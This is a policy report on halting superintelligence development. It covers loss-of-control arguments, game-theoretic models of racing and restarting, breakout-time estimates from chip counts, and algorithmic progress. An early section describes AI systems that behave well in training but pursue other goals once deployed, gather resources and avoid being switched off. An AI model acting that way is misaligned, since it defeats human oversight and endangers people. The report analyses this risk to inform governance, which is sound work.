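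Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the starkest version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, at least for superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default, which would threaten humanity's survival. In praising the book, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the competition a "suicide race". Lawfare points out that Yudkowsky's pessimism has hardly changed since 2022, when he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

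Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why control might fail. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, but developers know little about why it behaves as it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaved well in training might therefore pursue something else in use. Whatever its goals, it could achieve more of them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It could endanger people without being hostile to them, and Stephen Hawking compared their position to that of ants on land that engineers plan to flood. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a serious risk, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as nearly certain.

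An invented example shows what a restart would do if they are right. A rival has a 50% chance of building superintelligence before it fails or somebody stops it, and any builder has a 95% chance of losing control of what it builds. If the halting state stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 47.5%. If it restarts with the same independent chances, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 72%, and the state gets at most a 2.5% chance of building a superintelligence it can control. If the rival were certain to build superintelligence, a restart would only raise the chance of catastrophe from 95% to about 97%. The argument against restarting therefore matters most while the rival might still be stopped.

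Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments hold back even if a rival continues. The first article of their draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, forbids members to develop superintelligence "by any means" and makes no exception for when a non-member gets close to building it.

### If the winner keeps control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing: that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know it. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that saw a superintelligence project nearing completion would therefore have reason to attack it, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes that it hoped would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman make this argument without taking a position on how likely loss of control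 is.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a racing state might avoid such an attack by its rival, all unattractive. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The racing state might hide its project, which would be hard given the power, chips and people involved. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. A state restarting after a halt would probably be in such a close race, so it would be less likely to provoke a war but more likely to lose control of its AI.

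Rendall and colleagues doubt that war would follow so readily. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, or if a race worsened a crisis over Taiwan. Restarting therefore carries some risk of war, though nobody can say how much.

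Katzke and Futerman also raise the same concern about concentrated power as Plan A. Whoever commanded a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a restart, but it may not persuade the leaders who decide, since they might gain that power themselves.

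Building superintelligence first might not end the race. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the question of what advocates of racing would do after beating China by a year or two. Unless the winner used its lead to stop China, China would soon build its own superintelligence, bringing another chance of losing control.

### How the risk changes the choice

The table gives invented values for state A. Each state that builds superintelligence has an independent chance p of losing control of it. If either state loses control, the result is a catastrophe worth 0 to both.

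| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 8 | 2(1 − p) |
| A builds | 10(1 − p) | 6(1 − p)² |

The risk of losing control keeps this from being a prisoner's dilemma. If control were certain, each state would do better by building, whether or not the other did, and both would end up with a payoff of 6 instead of the 8 they would get if neither built.

| Chance of losing control | If B halts, A gets | If B builds, A gets | A's best choice |
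|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 by halting, 10 by building | 2 by halting, 6 by building | Build |
| 40% | 8 by halting, 6 by building | 1.2 by halting, 2.2 by building | Do what B does |
| 80% | 8 by halting, 2 by building | 0.4 by halting, 0.24 by building | Halt |

When B halts, A prefers to halt if p is above 20%, because 8 then exceeds 10(1 − p). When B builds, A prefers to halt only if p is above two-thirds, because 2(1 − p) then exceeds 6(1 − p)². B has the same payoffs, so when p is above two-thirds, each state prefers to halt whatever the other does.

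When the estimated danger is between 20% and two-thirds, both states want a mutual halt, but each will build if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence well. A Lowy Institute commentary uses the term "suicide region" for the situation in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. In this range, a rival's advance is a reason to restart, so the fifth view depends on a high estimate of the danger.

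The upper switching point depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If catastrophe counts as −20 instead of 0, the point falls from 67% to about 15%. But if living under a victorious rival is as bad as extinction, and both count as 0, A will build whenever B does unless loss of control is certain. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If it regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, it builds. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Some feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

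The result also depends on the assumption that a second builder adds to the danger. If only the first superintelligence mattered, and it were equally risky whoever built it, (1 − p)² in the table would become 1 − p. If its rival was building, A would then prefer to build too, at any risk short of certainty. Defenders of the fifth view would need a further argument, such as that competition makes both sides take less care.

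Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find similar switching points in a more detailed model. They fix the risk from racing at 15% and vary the cost of catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. With two equal states, a winner that takes everything and little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- Each state will pause if the other does once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
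- Each will pause even if the other races once it is about 8.9 times as bad.

Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers these figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

Unequal states may choose differently even when they agree about the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that would win 88% of races run at equal speed pauses, whatever its rival does, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the leader holds back while the follower tries to overtake it. They call this outcome "Subversion", and it is close to what opponents of an American halt fear. But a state that pauses in this model can still win, more slowly and without risk, so pausing is closer to careful pacing than to a halt.

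A government that resumed development in small steps could be tempted by each step even if it knew that the race as a whole was too dangerous. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player always earns more in a given round by developing unsafely. Over the whole game, two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore do better by staying safe once the risk of disaster passed about 13%, even though unsafe development would still earn more in every round.

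### The threat that disappears

A state that thinks restarting would probably kill everyone will not restart, and a rival can work that out. Gan states exactly when the threat is credible. After catching its rival, a state gains by restarting only if

chance of surviving a race × share of control regained > extra cost of development + added risk of catastrophe × value of survival.

The added risk is the difference in risk between both countries advancing and the rival advancing alone. In Gan's main example, where a race carries a 40% risk, the left side is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.8. The left side is larger, so the state restarts, and its threat to do so can deter the rival.

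With everything else held fixed, the threat to resume development stops being credible when the risk of a race reaches about 53%. At the 80% risk in Gan's more dangerous scenario, the left side is only 0.4, less than the extra cost of development alone. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so even perfect monitoring cannot deter one. An agreement in that scenario therefore cannot work before month 6.1, when safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat credible.

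The belief that makes a state willing to hold back can therefore weaken its ability to deter rivals. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, as in the earlier example, has almost no reason to resume development, and a rival that knows this can keep developing without fearing a race.

### If governments disagree

This would matter less if the rival were equally afraid. In Gan's main example, a country no longer has an incentive to cheat once it puts the risk of advancing alone above 34%. If both governments believed Yudkowsky and Soares, they would have little need to deter each other.

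The danger arises when the two states disagree about the risk. If A thinks a race carries an 80% risk, it won't restart. If B thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control, it expects a payoff of 3.7 from advancing alone, compared with 2.5 from keeping the pause. If B is right, A's restraint leaves it at B's mercy. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states assess the cost of catastrophe the same way, and leave differing beliefs to later work.

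Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If each of five states had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it could keep control, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did so. Officials may also knowingly accept a double-digit risk if losing to a rival seems intolerable. But Rendall and colleagues do not think China appears bent on racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, a state that resumed development to avoid losing such a race might prompt China to start racing.

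Beliefs can also change within months. Between May and September 2026, Amodei went from arguing for a bigger American lead to proposing a slowdown. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, cite expert warnings, polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that fear of losing control of AI has been rising since 2023. That fear could subside after an election or an apparent breakthrough in alignment.

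This uncertainty restores some deterrence, because a rival cannot be sure that a frightened government will remain so. In Gan's main example, if inspectors were certain to catch a breakout in time, a 32% chance that the other country would restart would be enough to deter it. If both countries thought a race carried an 80% risk but valued the other outcomes as before, a 21% chance would be enough, because a race would be much worse for the country that broke out.

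A state that won't resume development can make other threats, and fear of superintelligence makes some of them more credible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks, or physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival's superintelligence project. A government that expected the project to kill everyone would have more reason to attack it than one that only expected to fall behind.

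The halting state could also try to make the rival's project safer. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research partly because it would make the first developer more likely to know how to keep control. In the invented game above, lowering the chance of losing control from 80% to 40% would triple what A gets from staying out while B builds, from 0.4 to 1.2. But building would then be worth 2.2 to A, so the research would also give A a reason to restart.

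## How quickly an outsider could reach dangerous AI with the chips it has

Analysts have estimated breakout times for nuclear weapons for decades, and much the same calculation can be made for AI.

### Iran's breakout time

For nuclear weapons, breakout time usually means how long a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* gives the usual benchmark, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Centrifuges produce it by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to about 90%. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, lists four factors that set breakout time. The size and enrichment level of a country's uranium stockpile determine how much work remains, and the number and efficiency of its centrifuges determine how fast it can do that work.

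The 2015 nuclear deal limited all four. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calculates that these limits lengthened the breakout time to more than a year. Before the deal, John Kerry, then US secretary of state, had put it at "about two months", according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Other estimates were two to three months.

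The extra time shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to expand its enrichment again the next year. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) put the breakout time at roughly four months. By early 2024, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for seven bombs in a month, according to an analysis that Ford (2025) cites. At a steady pace, that is about one bomb every four days. JINSA thinks anything under two months makes it hard for the United States and its partners to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively. Since the air strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026, any new estimate has had to start from a guess about how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived.

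Iran's stockpile shortened the time considerably because by then it included uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%.

### The same calculation for AI

For AI, chips take the place of centrifuges:

breakout time = operations required ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a developer gets in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

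Suppose an outsider has 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. If training a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations (an assumed figure), training would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. If better algorithms cut the number of operations to a third, training would take about 96 days.

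The operations required include only those still to be done. A state that already has the weights of a strong model may only need to train that model further, much as Iran could start from uranium already enriched to 60%. Two states with identical chips can therefore have very different breakout times.

The assumed utilisation and chip speed are also uncertain. 张贝贝 (2026) reports in *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* that Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, reaches only 30 to 35% utilisation in the later training of very large models, compared with 40 to 50% for the H100. At 32.5% utilisation, training would take 356 days instead of 289. The assumed speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly that of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a developer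 who could train entirely in 8 bits might need only half as long.

### What the formula omits

The formula covers one successful training run, but a developer has to do a lot of research before that run. As described earlier, it may take four times the compute to double the speed of research. If the outsider with 100,000 chips needed a year of research before its 289-day run, the total would be 654 days. With four times as many chips, the research would take six months and the run 72 days, for a total of about 255 days. Quadrupling the chips would therefore make the whole project only about 2.6 times as fast.

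Runs also fail. If the run collapsed halfway and the developer had to start again, the 289 days would become 434.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, is even harder to fit into the formula. More chips let the model make more attempts at once, but they don't shorten a long task. If training took 200 successive rounds and each attempt took ten hours, the rounds would take 83 days however many chips the outsider had.

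The outsider also needs enough data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a network that uses three trillion parameters per token would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^27 operations. Problems with checkable answers may be even scarcer than text.

All of these would lengthen a breakout. But an outsider that stole a finished model would need no training run, so the formula doesn't give a guaranteed minimum time either.

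### Why uranium is easier

The most important difference is that nobody knows the critical quantity for AI. JINSA calculates with 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and the International Atomic Energy Agency with 25, so the choice between them changes the breakout time by about a quarter. For AI, one careful analyst might assume 10^26 operations and another 10^28, which changes the answer by a factor of a hundred. The formula also assumes that some amount of training with present methods would produce superintelligence, which may be false.

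The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. AI chips are also in ordinary commercial use, unlike weapons-grade uranium. Because the same hardware can both run and train models, a cluster that serves customers today could train a dangerous model next month.

A country that finishes enriching uranium still has to build a weapon, which gives others more time to act. A trained model is ready to use almost at once, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

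Even for uranium, estimates of how long a country would need to break out can't predict whether it will try, so the Arms Control Association thinks that restrictions on Iran's programme would work better alongside a strategy for influencing Tehran's decisions. Breakout estimates for AI are at least as limited in this way.

### How many chips China has

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tries to count every chip available to Chinese developers up to about the end of 2025. The count is in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's rated speed with that of an H100.

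| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide, or about 9% without the rented chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. It uses customs and production data for the years since 2022 to estimate that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72%, which is also close to the ratios of seven or nine to one quoted earlier. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, according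 to 商傳媒 (2026), but many of its chips are weak.

In ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, working from the amount of work Chinese AI systems do. He estimates that this work requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the total depends heavily on that assumed share. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

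Corvino's estimates are more useful for showing how little of this compute goes into training. Chinese developers together use about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year for training. At 40% utilisation, that is around 4 × 10^26 operations, less than half of what the single run in the example would take. Corvino estimates that a dedicated pool of about 128,000 H100-equivalents could do this work. To break out, China would therefore have to use its chips quite differently than it does now, perhaps by taking many of them away from paying customers.

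The table shows how long a run would take with different numbers of chips, all at 40% utilisation.

| Chips used together (H100-equivalents) | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 (1% of China's estimated total) | 103 days | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 100,000 (the example) | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1.8 million (China's total without rented chips) | 2 days | 16 days | 161 days |
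| 2.8 million (China's estimated total) | 1 day | 10 days | 103 days |

The last two rows are unrealistic because the chips are of many kinds and spread across many places. Training needs fast connections between chips, so the largest clusters matter more than the national total. China's largest clusters are fairly small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

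A cluster that DeepSeek plans in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is close to the example. According to 张贝贝, it will have 160,000 chips and should open in 2027 or 2028. If the chips were as powerful as the average chip Huawei makes in 2026, they would equal about 94,000 H100s. At 32.5% utilisation, the cluster would take about 380 days to perform 10^27 operations.

### How many it can make

Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as Zakaria estimates Chinese companies had made in total before then, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will make that year.

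Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Many of the chips it makes in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Processors are less of a problem, as SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of them a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei.

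These comparisons with Nvidia are much less useful for estimating breakout time than for predicting who would win a race. Even one per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei put that many in one cluster, it could perform 10^27 operations in about four months.

However, new production would add little to a short breakout. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to manufacture from start to finish, versus about three for similar chips at TSMC. So a government that ordered more chips when it decided to break out would go without them for most of the first year and would depend mainly on the chips it already had.

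### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggling is hard to measure because nobody knows how much of it goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these cases cover 10% to 80% of smuggled chips, and separately estimates the total from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. Combining the two methods gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is almost 50% higher than Zakaria's, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

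Smuggled chips may also be harder to use in a large cluster because Nvidia won't repair them. ChinaTalk leaves open how well other engineers could repair them.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often use advanced chips legally by renting them abroad. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers had reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

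The Carnegie Endowment and Anthropic both report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in Southeast Asian data centres. This is evidence against Zakaria, who doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A developer can send its data and code to the data centre once and train the model there.

Some use of foreign chips was allegedly illegal even then. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) adds that neither company responded to requests for comment.

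### The November rule on remote access

On 19 November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls by renting compute (BIS, 2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

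The rule applies above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than a century to perform 10^27 operations, but only 38 days to perform 10^24, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A company might try to rent slightly less than the threshold at each of many sites, but the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one.

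Moonshot reportedly expects that losing all access to overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to postpone its next flagship model to the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because of the rule.

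If Moonshot's releases depended only on training compute, a doubled interval between releases would mean that it gets about half its compute abroad. If they depended on research, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, the share would be about three-quarters. In either case, one company's release schedule does not show how long a breakout would take China. On Zakaria's figures, losing every rented chip would cut China's total by a little over a third, and a run on all the remaining chips would take about 1.6 times as long. A Chinese government set on a breakout could also give one developer the chips of several others, which Moonshot cannot arrange itself.

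The rule does matter for a halt, because halting states can cut off rented chips within days if the chips' owners cooperate, but they can't easily take back chips inside China. The more a rival relies on renting, the more its breakout time depends on others' decisions, so a rule that pushes Chinese developers towards their own chips could eventually leave halting states with less control.

### Other outsiders

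If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, about 18% is everywhere else. That is around 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, more than China had. But these chips are spread over many countries, and their owners are often American. Five American companies, led by Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese companies also rent some of the chips outside both countries.

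A country with 1% of the world total in its territory would have had 200,000 H100-equivalents. If its government seized them and connected them in one cluster, then by the formula it would need 145 days to perform 10^27 operations. Few people would believe that a country without a leading AI company could do it that quickly, because the formula omits other things such a country would lack: researchers, tested training code and a strong model to start from. It might, however, get a strong model from published weights.

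The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. As a result, most new chips in those countries belong to owners the US government can regulate.

### What would narrow the estimate

The number of rented chips is probably the easiest part of the count to improve. ChinaTalk recommends making cloud providers identify their customers and report how much compute Chinese companies use. Without such reports, the upper limit on rented chips is very high, since about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

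Customs records can help estimate how many chips are smuggled. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest smuggling case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000, if it was all spent on AI chips.

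Independent tests of Huawei's systems would show how much of their rated speed developers can actually use. Figures for Chinese memory production would show how fast the stock of chips can grow. Any count of chips also needs frequent updates because, by Epoch AI's calculation, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Even a perfect count of an outsider's chips would leave most of the uncertainty, because the top of Zakaria's range for China's total is only 2.7 times the bottom, while plausible guesses at the number of operations required can differ a hundredfold. Narrowing those guesses would require developers to report how much compute went into each model, and evaluators to test every model for the same dangerous capabilities. Once one model has a capability, the compute used to train it is an upper limit on what an outsider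 would need, at least if the outsider knows the same methods. No model yet provides such a limit for superintelligence, so analysts would have to extrapolate from weaker models, and in a halt the leading developers would stop producing new ones.

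## How far better algorithms, distillation and open weights let outsiders catch up

An outsider can get closer to dangerous AI each year even if it gets no more chips. Some of its progress comes from its own research, and much of the rest from the leading developers. If the leaders halted, only some of this help would stop.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of capability and compare how much compute different models needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to pass some test took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a model that took 10^25 passes two years later. Efficiency has risen ninefold, or threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms, since all of them let a model do the same things with less compute.

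In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of algorithmic progress of threefold a year, taken from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also led by Ho, puts the rate at about sixfold. The 2024 paper measured how well models predict text, while the later one combined scores from many benchmarks, so it can also pick up gains from reinforcement learning. After three years, a threefold rate would let each chip do the work of 27 of today's, and a sixfold rate would let it do the work of 216.

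Neither rate captures all the work involved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must work hard just to keep ever faster chips busy. If a company gets the same percentage of its chips' rated speed every year, this work adds nothing to its measured algorithmic progress, but a newcomer with the same chips would probably get a lower percentage. So an outsider that has read every published method may still be less efficient than the companies that developed those methods.

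Progress seems to have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%.

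That does not mean the compute requirement now falls sevenfold each year, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March, and applied two years of research at once. The company could then have trained several larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. If gw is right, the recent rate will not last.

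Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and it attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. An outsider with a decent pretrained model could therefore improve it a good deal without lowering its loss.

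In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) thinks this is very bad for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would make AI research public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would cut this to about 10^26.

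Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. In May, Anthropic had credited most of the gains to greater use of compute, but over a period of more than a decade. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so even a company that gets most of its gains from better algorithms may need many chips to find them.

### How long a cap on chips would last

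The draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their rated speed, these perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations a year.

A run of 10^26 operations is about 500 times as large. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes after

ln 500 ÷ ln r years.

After 5.7 years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, or 3.5 years of sixfold gains, 16 chips running for a year could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table also shows larger clusters and the sixtyfold rate that MIRI considered possible for developers who are catching up with others.

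| Unmonitored H100s | Gap to 10^26 operations | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500-fold | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 79-fold | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 8-fold | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is probably the most worrying for a halt, because Scher and colleagues are unsure that governments could find a hidden site with 1,000 chips. Even if they could, the 16-chip limit would have to keep shrinking. A home computer with one good graphics card is perhaps a hundredth as powerful as 16 H100s, so at a threefold rate it would reach the same point about four years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason they favor banning the research instead.

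The calculation probably overstates the danger of small clusters. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 H100s can comfortably train a network of only about 80 billion parameters. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. Someone with 16 H100s would have to get the same abilities from less than a fifth as many parameters, or accept much slower training.

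Small clusters may also gain less from each new method. By the usual estimates, training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models to see how much each had contributed, and added published estimates for the others. Together, these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute. Efficiency at small scale has therefore risen much more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. If it only doubled each year, 16 chips would need nine years to close the gap, instead of 5.7 or 3.5.

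The rates also depend on who is doing the research. Nobody with 16 chips could have run the experiments behind the historical trend. If the leading developers stopped and the rest of the world could sustain only about 1.7-fold progress a year, the square root of a threefold rate, the cap would last roughly eleven years.

However, one discovery as important as the transformer could use up years of the margin at once. Outsiders can also start from existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Sixteen H100s would need 20 to 25 years to repeat either run, but anyone can download both models.

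### What open weights hand over

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of its training without having to repeat it. They can run the model without permission, train it further and, as Anthropic warns, remove its safeguards. They don't get the training data, the code or records of failed experiments. Weights are therefore more useful for matching a model than for building its successor, although further training can improve a model a lot, as the difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft agreement's limit on further training, 10^23 operations, in about six months.

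Estimates of how far the best open models lag behind the frontier differ by a factor of two or more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In a reply to Abu Baker on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), StanislavKrym put Kimi's lag at six months. Kimi came out on 23 October with a score of 162 on Epoch AI's capability index, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April.

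The choice of test accounts for part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

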